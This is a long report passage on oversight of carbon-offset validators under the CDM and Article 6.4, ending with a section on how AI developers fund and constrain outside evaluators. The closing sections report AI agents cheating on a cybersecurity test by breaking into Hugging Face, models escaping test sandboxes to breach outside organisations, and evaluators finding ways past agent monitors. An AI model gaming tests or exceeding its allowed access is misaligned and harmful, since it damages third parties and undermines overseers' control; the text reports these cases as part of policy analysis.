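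The campaign group CDM Watch, which later became Carbon Market Watch, wanted much stricter rules. It proposed a spot check after two requests for review, automatic suspension after three failures to meet a key requirement, and fines. The spot-check rule would not have worked. According to Carbon Market Watch's own *Record of project and issuance reviews based on DOE non-compliance*, 660 projects requested registration in 2009 and 367 of them drew a request for review. At that rate, an average validator would have triggered a spot check after about four projects, and the Accreditation Panel would have been inspecting every busy validator continuously.

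### How bad a validator could be before a spot check

The score at the centre of the new system was an average:

score = total weight of the problems in a validator's requests ÷ number of its requests decided

The secretariat gave each problem a weight. The scale for requests for registration, which Schneider and Mohr reproduced, ran from 0 to 5.

| Weight | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Board's own rules were missing or ambiguous |
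| 1 | Papers with missing or inconsistent information |
| 2 | Late corrections, or a query that the validator closed without explanation |
| 3 | No proper public consultation, or incomplete checks on minor figures in the investment analysis |
| 4 | No site visit and no reason for skipping it |
| 5 | An error that could let a non-additional project through, or an incorrect baseline |

The thresholds were 0.5 and 3.0 for registration requests, and 0.5 and 1.5 for credit requests. Suppose a validator submits 100 projects for registration and makes one serious error, with a weight of 5, in each of ten. Its score is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5, just enough for a notice. To reach 3.0, it would have to make one serious error in each of 60 projects. If a share *p* of a validator's requests contains one serious error each and there are no other errors, its score is 5*p*.

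| Type of request | Share with a serious error that brings a notice | Share with a serious error that brings a proposal for a spot check |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | 10% | 60% |
| Credits | 10% | 30% |

Schneider and Mohr made the same calculation for registration and recommended much lower thresholds. Even the first threshold was lenient. The Board rejected 7 per cent of the projects in Schneider and Mohr's 2010 rating. If each rejection had counted as one serious error, an average validator would have scored 0.35 for its rejections, too low to receive even a notice.

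In practice a validator could reach the thresholds sooner, because a bad file seldom has only one error. If every faulty project also contained an unchecked minor figure (weight 3) and an inconsistency in the papers (weight 1), its total weight would be 9, and the validator would reach the spot-check threshold when about a third of its projects were faulty. Small errors could also add up to the same score as serious ones. A validator with three small inconsistencies in every file and no serious errors would score 3.0, the same as one that misjudged additionality in six of every ten projects.

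The more important weakness was that the score counted only the errors that the secretariat or the Board had noticed. If they caught half of all additionality errors, a validator that got additionality wrong every time would score 2.5, and that score would not trigger a spot check. The research on Indian wind farms and Chinese factories suggests that the secretariat and the Board missed many of these errors.

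In the first published scores, BVC scored 1.59 and DNV 1.11 for requests for registration in the first half of 2010, according to UNFCCC. Both scores were well past the first threshold and far from the second. BVC, the worst-rated of the large validators, would have had to make nearly twice as many errors of the same weight before the Board received a proposal to check it. For requests for credits, DNV scored 0.79, enough for a notice, and BVC scored 0.46.

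The CDM Executive Board had deliberately set the thresholds high. Its *Implementation Plan of the Policy Framework to Monitor Performance and Address Non-Compliance* described "zero-tolerance" as a longer-term aim. The Board wanted the first thresholds to reflect how validators were then performing, to avoid "major and unmanageable disruption", and planned to lower them over time. This was a practical start, since strict thresholds would probably have caught most of the large validators at once. But it based the limit on validators' existing performance rather than on how many false credits the scheme could bear.

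The system was also slow. In May 2010 the Board learned that the secretariat had too few decided cases to assess any validator. The public table for January to June 2010 used decisions made up to 31 March 2011, so outsiders could not see a validator's score until at least nine months after the period ended. Still, publication was an improvement on the earlier secrecy and met a request the Kyoto countries had made in December 2008.

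### Credits that validators never had to replace

The UNFCCC rules already required a suspended validator to replace any excess credits issued because of its faulty reports, a much harsher sanction than a notice.

A large validator could have faced a substantial bill. Projects verified by DNV had received more than a quarter of the 203 million credits issued by late 2008, or over 50 million. If a review had found 1 per cent of them to be excessive, DNV would have had to buy about 500,000 credits, which would have cost roughly €7 million to €8 million at Green's 2008 prices. That risk would have given validators a reason to refuse doubtful claims regardless of who paid their fees.

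The rule was an imperfect remedy because the replacement credits could have come from wind farms that would have been built anyway. Cancelling those credits would have done little for the atmosphere, but supplying them would still have cost the validator money.

According to Schneider and Mohr, no validator had replaced any credits by July 2010. The replacement rule could take effect only after the Board had found significant deficiencies in a particular report and appointed another company to review it. The spot checks had examined how DNV and SGS ran their offices but had not examined the credits. The Board also had no procedure for deciding which deficiencies were significant or who should do the review.

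In December 2009 the Board asked the secretariat to write a procedure for reviewing deficient reports in time for its March meeting. By late May there was only an outline, which covered finding significant deficiencies, choosing a second validator, reviewing and correcting the reports, and acting on the results. The Board noted that it might have to ask the Kyoto countries to clarify their rule, and asked for a draft at a future meeting. Its decisions on accreditation in July did not include the procedure. It is unclear whether the Board used its power to order such reviews after that.

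The same gap helps explain why the Board did not order a second look at projects already registered, either when it suspended DNV and SGS or when it reinstated them. The follow-up visits dealt with corrective actions. In February 2010, CDM Watch was still complaining about registered projects and issued credits that had "slipped through". Projects still waiting for a decision got more scrutiny, and the Board rejected five of DNV's at the meeting where it reinstated the company. But verifiers took a registered project's baseline as given, so a mistake by DNV in 2007 could have gone on producing credits for years.

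DNV had validated nearly 600 of the 1,186 projects registered by October 2008. The whole industry was starting about 160 validations a month, so re-examining all of DNV's projects would have taken as much work as nearly four months of new validations. Reviewing a random sample would have taken far less. If a second validator had reviewed 30 of DNV's projects this way and found no serious errors, the Board could have been about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten of DNV's approvals were seriously wrong. Ten serious errors would have given the Board good grounds for a wider review. Either way, the Board would have learned much more about the credits than it did from the spot checks.

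### A market that depended on a few companies

The Board could not suspend a large validator without hurting developers who had done nothing wrong. DNV's share of the market depends on which projects are counted. SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009) and Reuters both report that it validated close to 50 per cent of registered projects. River Resource Hub put its share at about half of the projects that applied for registration when the Board suspended DNV, but at only a third of the projects submitted when the Board reinstated it.

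DNV could have had a larger share of registered projects than of new applications, because it was one of the first companies accredited. But both of River Resource Hub's figures seem to describe applications, so at least one of them is imprecise. According to Down To Earth's *UN suspended project verifier*, DNV had verified about half of the registered projects. "Verified" is probably a mistake for "validated", since projects that DNV had verified accounted for just over a quarter of credits. There is no comparable percentage for SGS, but Fortson and Warren called it the world's largest auditor of clean-energy projects in September 2009.

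The suspension soon affected companies that used DNV. The carbon developer Camco (2008) told investors that nine verifications covering about 776,000 tonnes, due by the end of March 2009, would be delayed until later that year. Those credits would have been worth roughly €10 million to €12 million at Green's prices. Camco had promised its buyers only its best efforts, so it did not owe them replacements. A developer that had guaranteed delivery would have had to find credits elsewhere. Holliday, in *DNV suspension hits CER issuance pipeline*, also expected delays, although she found that the market remained robust.

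The Accreditation Panel observed that the shortage of validators in some industries had led to significant delays, possible breaches of contract and market disruption. The Board suspended the largest validator despite this shortage, so it must have been at least somewhat willing to accept the consequences.

DNV's suspension may have caused trouble at SGS, which reportedly took on much of DNV's work and could not cope. If the report is right, suspending one overstretched validator added to the strain on another. The extra work was probably mostly new business, because DNV kept its existing contracts.

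The Accreditation Panel met ten days after the Board suspended SGS and considered how to protect projects caught by a suspension. It discussed four approaches:

- suspending only some of a company's offices or activities;
- requiring contracts between developers and validators to settle who was liable in a suspension, with insurance to cover it;
- having the Board hire another validator directly to finish the stranded work;
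- using other sanctions in place of suspension.

The panel recommended the first and last of these, along with clear criteria for suspension, and wanted more analysis of the other two. According to UNFCCC, the Board agreed on a set of measures in October 2009 but accepted that some harm to projects was inevitable. In March 2010, the Board suspended KEMCO in only 12 of its 15 scopes.

Accrediting more companies made a bigger difference. In 2009 the Board simplified its procedure so that a company applying for renewal could be accredited in every scope, for both validation and verification, after one successful on-site assessment. The number of accredited companies rose to 27 by October 2009 and to 37 by March 2011, according to the CDM Accreditation Panel (2011). By September 2009 the panel thought that suspending one or two validators would no longer leave developers with too few to choose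 from. The Board suspended TÜV SÜD for longer than DNV or SGS, which fits this view.

The easier route had drawbacks. In its annual report, the Board acknowledged that the new approach would need robust and continuous monitoring to work, but it did not start calculating scores until it had requests from January 2010 to count. Some of the companies it accredited in the meantime did poorly. The China Quality Certification Center was accredited in 13 scopes in the year to October 2009 and had failed a performance assessment by February 2010. The Korean Standards Association, accredited in the same 12 months, had failed one by July 2010.

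More validators also meant more competition for clients, which Lund's sources blamed for low prices and superficial checks. Having more validators made it easier for the Board to suspend one, but also for developers to leave a strict one.

### Sanctions after 2010

Before the end of July 2010, the Board ordered a new spot check of DNV at the same meeting that lifted the suspensions of TÜV SÜD and KEMCO. It had closed the follow-up to the first check less than six months earlier, and it gave no reason for the new one in its report. Three meetings later, it ended the check and confirmed DNV's accreditation, after agreeing to exclude DNV's sites in India and China, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

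The decision rested on a check that left out DNV's Indian and Chinese sites, which is puzzling because China and India were the two largest sources of credits. Validators had declared 64 regional offices by September 2009, and the Accreditation Panel was working out how to select offices for separate assessment, so it may have planned to inspect the Indian and Chinese sites in another way.

The Board threatened to withdraw TÜV SÜD's accreditation if the company did not complete its corrections within six months (CDM Executive Board, 2010). All four suspended companies regained their rights within six months. The Accreditation Panel's tally of departures as of March 2011 listed ten withdrawn applications, three rejected applications and one expired accreditation, but no expulsions. The threat may have been effective enough that the Board never had to carry it out, but validators also had no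 precedent showing that it would.

Scores later became more important than suspensions in the Board's routine supervision. Under the UNFCCC's *Procedure on performance monitoring of designated operational entities*, these scores help determine the number and type of performance assessments a validator faces, as well as its regular office visits and spot checks. A validator with poor scores can therefore expect more inspections even if the Board never suspends it. This is closer to the system the Kyoto countries asked for in 2008, but it is unclear how often a bad score has led to a suspension.

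For years, the monitoring also left out cases in which the Board had approved a request despite finding problems with the validator's work. A draft revision that UNFCCC prepared in 2020 was meant to cover them. These cases can be informative because a company that approves ten projects without checking their investment figures has failed to do its job each time, even if all ten turn out to be sound.

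The CDM is much smaller than it was in 2008, but UNFCCC still scores its validators. The *Tenth annual analysis report to the CDM Executive Board* (2025) places a validator in a "red zone" when an indicator exceeds its threshold, and an eleventh annual report (2026) followed. UNFCCC has drawn up a similar monitoring procedure for the Article 6.4 mechanism, the Paris Agreement's crediting scheme. That procedure also rates validators by the failures identified in their requests, so their scores will again depend on how many of their mistakes others detect.

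## Could someone other than the project developer have paid?

Someone else could have paid. In September 2009 the CDM's Accreditation Panel considered having the Board hire the validators, listed one argument for the idea and six against, and advised the Board to leave hiring to developers. Its objections were mostly administrative, and some applied equally to the existing system. The best evidence for a different arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a new way of hiring, paying and checking pollution auditors cut false reporting by about 80 per cent. But that trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

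### The proposal that the Board hire validators

In December 2008, the Kyoto countries asked the Board how to make validators more impartial and independent. The CDM Accreditation Panel discussed the question on 21–23 September 2009 and answered it in its *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009).

The argument for having the Board hire validators was that it would remove "any potential temptations" to favour the developer, because validators would depend on the Board for future work. The panel did not try to estimate how strong the temptation was, and the Board's findings on TÜV SÜD came six months later.

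However, the panel worried that validators could not plan their staffing if the Board assigned projects, because they could not predict how many would come or from which industries and regions. It also feared that the Board would not know which validators had staff free and might hire one that could not do the work. But overloading was already a risk when developers did the hiring, as the gaps in contract review at DNV and SGS suggest. The Board could have asked each validator to declare its capacity in every sectoral scope and stopped assigning it work at that limit.

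The Board might also have hired a validator without knowing that a related company had helped to develop the project. It would have had to rely on validators to disclose such ties, as it already did under rules that made them declare their groups' involvement in CDM projects. It could have required validators to turn down projects in which they had an interest.

Legal liability was a harder problem. The panel asked whether the Board or the validator would be liable if the Board rejected a project because of the validator's incompetence. Under the existing system, the developer had a contract with the validator, which had to carry insurance. If the Board had signed that contract instead, a disappointed developer might have made a claim against the Board. The Board would also have had a reason to play down the faults of companies it had hired. It could have avoided some of these problems by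 choosing the validator and setting the price but letting the developer sign the contract.

The panel expected many disputes over how the Board allocated projects. A lottery weighted by capacity would have left validators little to dispute except the capacity figures, but it would not have rewarded good work. If the Board had sent more projects to the validators it considered strict, the others would probably have contested its judgement each time.

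Fair and transparent allocation would also have taken a lot of work, as the panel said, and the secretariat was already slow to recruit staff. But the Board could have started with only hydropower and wind projects, where additionality was especially doubtful.

The panel wrote only one line about the last objection, how to pay the validators. The Board already charged developers a registration fee, so it could have charged them for validation too. But it would have needed to collect the money before the work began, because a fund that depended on fees from registered projects would have shrunk whenever validators were strict.

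Workload and hidden conflicts of interest were therefore problems under either system. Liability and logistics were the most serious drawbacks of switching to direct hiring. The panel evidently did not think they ruled the idea out entirely, because it remained open to having the Board hire validators for projects stranded by a suspension, which would have raised the same questions on a smaller scale.

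### Two opposite recommendations

The panel recommended that developers continue to hire validators, with tighter rules on conflicts of interest. It considered banning validators and their related companies from all other business, which it thought would remove every risk to their independence. The ban would have done so only if the developer's fee was not itself a risk. The panel decided against a complete ban, which would have shut out companies that had built skills and market share in consultancy or project development.

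The panel proposed a narrower ban instead. A validator could not check a client's projects if it or a related company had done any work for that client other than independent checks against a standard. If a validator's sister company had advised a cement producer on one factory, for example, the validator could not have checked the producer's offset project at another. The panel also wanted clearer rules for the impartiality committee, a body within each validator that watches for conflicts of interest. Assessors had found that the accreditation standard needed to explain who should sit on the committee and what it could do if managers ignored its advice.

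These were sensible changes, but a validator with no other business with a developer would still have wanted that developer's next contract.

In 2010, Lund recommended that the Board both select and pay the validators. In her thesis, she added that allocating the work would let the Board favour validators that checked projects rigorously. She also considered whether using private companies had been the mistake, since a public inspectorate would not have had to compete for clients. But she concluded that a better contract with private companies could remove the conflict of loyalties.

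Lund's case rested on incentives and the panel's on administration, so they largely did not address each other's arguments. Her proposal would also have required the Board to recognise rigorous validators, which would have been difficult. The Board's performance scores counted only the errors that it or the secretariat had noticed, so they might have favoured validators whose mistakes were hard to spot. Developers kept their power to hire, and in 2013 Lund still described them as contracting and paying the validators.

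### The trial in Gujarat

Neither side had a comparison of different ways to hire auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published one from another industry in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), after working with Gujarat's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010.

Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to hire and pay a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator. The safeguards on paper included recertifying audit teams every two years and limiting each team to 15 factories a year. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed inaccurate reports.

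In practice, nobody trusted the reports. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably reporting measurements they had not taken.

The study covered all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that the researchers judged subject to the audit rule. They randomly put 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

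- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, giving audit firms work in proportion to their number of certified teams.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These repeat tests were called back-checks.
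- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The back-checks showed that the old system's results were largely false. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, auditors reported 93 per cent of factories as within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as the next table shows.

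| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 84 per cent of readings as legal, against 56 per cent in the back-checks. The paper uses this gap of 29 percentage points as its measure of false reporting. Under the new system the gap fell to about five points, a drop of roughly 80 per cent.

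Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and reported it more honestly under the new terms. This makes it harder to blame poor auditing on incompetence alone, at least in Gujarat.

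Factories under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. For one common measure of organic pollution in waste water, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at factories whose effluent received no further treatment. A fall of that size would therefore be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is larger than the legal limit of 30.

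Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A moderately dirty factory therefore risked little from a truthful report. The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on very high readings from a few factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the readings were genuine.

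### Why the trial cannot settle who should pay

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still invent readings or take a bribe from the factory. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still skip the measurements.

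There is some evidence about the separate parts. Reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately if another of their factories had recently had a back-check. But neither comparison was randomized, and neither concerns who paid. The higher fee might also have made reports more truthful, whoever paid it, by giving auditors enough money to take samples.

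The trial also did not test a levy on the factories, because the researchers raised the money for the fund. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and that the benefit from lower pollution was about $7,300, but called these figures tentative. They warned that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

Back-checks could have tested the quantities that carbon offset verifiers certified, such as electricity output or captured methane, much as an engineering college can measure a factory's chimney again ten days later. But nobody can measure whether a developer would have built a wind farm without credits, so a back-check on additionality would have been a second opinion based on largely the same documents.

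Paying validators for accuracy would have been difficult for the same reason. The Board could have held back part of each validator's fee for a few years and then compared the output assumed in the investment analysis with the plant's metered output. This would have caught a hydro plant that had understated its output by 22 per cent, but not a developer that exaggerated the return its investors required or a government that had lowered its electricity prices because credits were available.

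### Arrangements between the two extremes

The Board had options between the existing system and running the whole market itself. The one closest to the Gujarat trial is a levy, in which developers pay a standard charge to the regulator, which assigns and pays the validator. The developer still bears the cost but can't choose or dismiss its validator. If, for illustration, a validation cost $25,000 and the Board charged each developer $30,000, the extra $5,000 would pay for a full second validation of one project in five, leaving aside administration. However, the regulator would take on the allocation and liability problems that the panel described, and it might become reluctant to expose failures by its own appointees.

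Compulsory rotation is simpler, because it only limits how long a validator can keep a client. It would have suited verification, which a developer needed repeatedly for the same project. A validation was usually a single job, so rotation would have had to apply across all of a developer's projects. But the developer would still have picked the next company, and could have picked a lenient one. In Gujarat, auditors falsified more than a quarter of their readings despite a three-year limit. Each new auditor also has to learn about the client from the beginning. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

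Fixed fees would have stopped validators from winning clients by charging less and checking less, which Lund's sources described as a common problem. But developers would still have chosen their validators, and validators unable to compete on price might have competed harder on leniency. The CDM Accreditation Panel considered only a ceiling on fees, as a way to make validation more available in developing countries. It feared that a ceiling would drive companies out of the market and wanted a thorough analysis before anyone introduced one. A minimum fee would have made more sense for protecting quality, since a ceiling doesn't stop validators from undercutting each other.

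A second check paid for by the regulator would have disturbed the market least. Developers could have kept choosing their own validators while the Board paid other companies to repeat a random sample of the work. At the 2008 rate of 160 validations a month, a 20 per cent sample would have meant 32 repeat validations a month, just over one for each of the 27 companies accredited by late 2009. But these companies were competitors, so they might have gone easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment, or been too harsh in order to damage a rival. In Gujarat, colleges that never audited the factories in the study did the repeat checks, which avoided this problem. The CDM would have needed similar outsiders with enough expertise, and they were in short supply.

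Of these changes, only a second check would have found errors while letting developers choose their validators. Its effect would have depended on the consequences for validators that failed it, and the Board was slow to use any sanction except suspension.

### Who hires validators under the Paris Agreement

Under the Article 6.4 mechanism, where a Supervisory Body has the Board's role, project developers still hire the validators. The current version of UNFCCC's *Article 6.4 activity cycle procedure for projects*, in force since 7 August 2025, requires a developer to submit its design document to an accredited validator "contracted by the activity participants", meaning developers and other project partners. It uses the same wording for verification.

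The procedure requires a company other than the project's validator to do the first verification after a project is registered or its crediting period is renewed. The validator can do later verifications. An earlier draft, UNFCCC's *Article 6.4 mechanism activity cycle procedure for projects*, listed three options: no restriction, a restriction on the first verification only, or a restriction on all of them. The Supervisory Body had asked for these options to make sure that enough validators were available and could compete fairly. It chose to restrict only the first verification, which is looser than the CDM's original rule that a project's validator could not verify it without the Board's permission.

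Supervision of validators is more systematic than in the CDM's early years. A validator has to tell the secretariat about a planned site visit at least four weeks ahead, so that the secretariat can select the job for a performance assessment. This assessment is weaker than a Gujarat back-check if the validator knows that assessors are watching, because the validator can take more care on that job than on others.

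Later work on the rules has focused on conflicts of interest, as the Accreditation Panel recommended in 2009. A draft revision of UNFCCC's *Article 6.4 accreditation* standard proposed counting family relationships when deciding which bodies are related to a validator, and adding a contract clause that requires the developer to give the validator full access to the project. A May 2026 clarification of the standard (UNFCCC, 2026) still defined a validator's client as the project participant it serves under contract.

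Some of the panel's objections to direct hiring are weaker under these rules than they were in 2009. Developers must now tell the secretariat a planned project's location, technology and expected emission cuts, and then send it the design document. The secretariat therefore knows what work is coming before validation is complete, and could use this to assign validators. It also already collects some payments in advance. When a project needs permission to depart from certain environmental and social safeguards, the secretariat bills the developer, and the request lapses if the developer does not pay within 30 days. The Supervisory Body could collect a validation levy in much the same way, although it would still have to decide who was liable for a bad validation.

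## Who pays and checks the outside evaluators of AI models today?

AI developers choose their outside evaluators, much as project developers chose validators under the CDM, but they don't always pay them. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, is funded mainly by donations and refuses fees from AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays the consulting firm Accenture to examine its safety work. Evaluators need a developer's permission to test a model before its release, and as of November 2026 developers still set the terms of that testing. Few rules require anyone to check whether an evaluator is competent. Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but the developers will hire the auditors themselves.

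According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and others check for bad behaviour such as lying. Other reviews examine a company's safety procedures. An organisation that is good at one kind of evaluation may have little experience of another.

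### Fees, free access and public money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which publishes its funding policy, says its money comes from individuals, foundations, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European Union's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. It cannot accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction.

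In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, according to its *Updates*. It needs large donations partly because it competes with AI companies for staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, explained that the companies' safety arguments are becoming more complex, so METR has to employ people who might otherwise work for those companies.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and describes the amount as significant. Companies normally charge by the token, a unit of text a few letters long. If an evaluator ran a model ten times on each of 200 tasks, at $50 per attempt, free tokens would save it $100,000. METR also uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering.

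With donations on this scale, METR could probably pay for the tokens to test a model that is already on sale. An unreleased model isn't on sale, so METR can test it only if the developer agrees. METR's *Featured Research* labels each risk assessment either as a partnership or as having no company involvement. Of the 22 assessments up to September 2026, 19 were partnerships. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone could download.

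OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers payment to outside evaluators willing to accept it, and describes its approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI provides funding or subsidised computing and never makes payment depend on favourable results. An evaluator could still hope that a favourable report would bring more work, but it would not lose its fee for an unfavourable one.

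METR turns down the fee, but a commercial tester such as Irregular has to earn its income from customers. In July 2025, when Irregular was still called Pattern Labs, OpenAI named it as an outside tester alongside METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave these testers early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release.

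The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute does not need developers' money, but it still needs their cooperation. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given the British institute and its American counterpart early access to o3.

### Who approves what an evaluator publishes

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed in its summary of the results that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Stan Ventures had described OpenAI's reviews as a way to keep proprietary or risky information private without influencing the conclusions. Legal review fits that purpose, but review by communications staff is harder to explain, because their job includes protecting the company's reputation.

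METR had already secured better terms for a different kind of report. In February and March 2026 it examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the reasoning those models write out before they answer, and a wide range of confidential information.

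According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report, and the companies had no right to approve it. They saw a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies kept some control in other ways. Any of them could withdraw without public notice until it had approved information for the report, so readers might never have learned that it had taken part. Companies could also have confidential details removed. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective.

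METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. That is a reasonable editorial standard, but METR might have left out fewer such claims about a company whose cooperation it did not need.

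METR accepted no payment for this work, so fees can't explain its caution. But it depended on the companies for access and hoped to repeat the exercise later in the year. One reader commented under the report that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the METR researchers directly involved receive information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects developers' secrets, but few colleagues can check the work before publication.

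Investigations after an incident have also depended on the developer's consent. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony.

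### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators, known in the industry as embedded evaluators, into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic said they would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch how the company trains its models, talk to staff, and investigate decisions that a test of the finished model would not reveal.

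Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, which is led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, so Accenture could lose more than its evaluation fee if it upsets Anthropic. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

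Anthropic also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. By mid-October it had given six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a leading AI developer. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow long-established procedures.

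Small teams can still find faults in a short visit. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR reported a similar result after one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI. But a team of one or two cannot establish that it has found most of the faults.

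The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Under one proposal, company employees would have observed the evaluators at work.

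Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether major redactions had been made.

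During these negotiations OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and embedded evaluators rely heavily on conversations with staff.

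OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the terms and argues that they fall well short of employee-level access:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, or about two person-years of work. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
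- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It had proposed a broader survey.
- **Transluce** will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for about six weeks. According to Mowshowitz, it cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

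Apollo has the clearest published terms. It will produce two reports, including an account of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but they might not know what it was.

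Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also notes that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He still welcomes the agreements, because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them and he considers the evaluators credible.

### When the tests themselves went wrong

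Cybersecurity tests usually take place in sealed environments, where a model can attack imitation targets without reaching real ones. In 2026 some of these environments failed, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the open internet and then entered the real systems of three outside organisations (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, and METR began an investigation.

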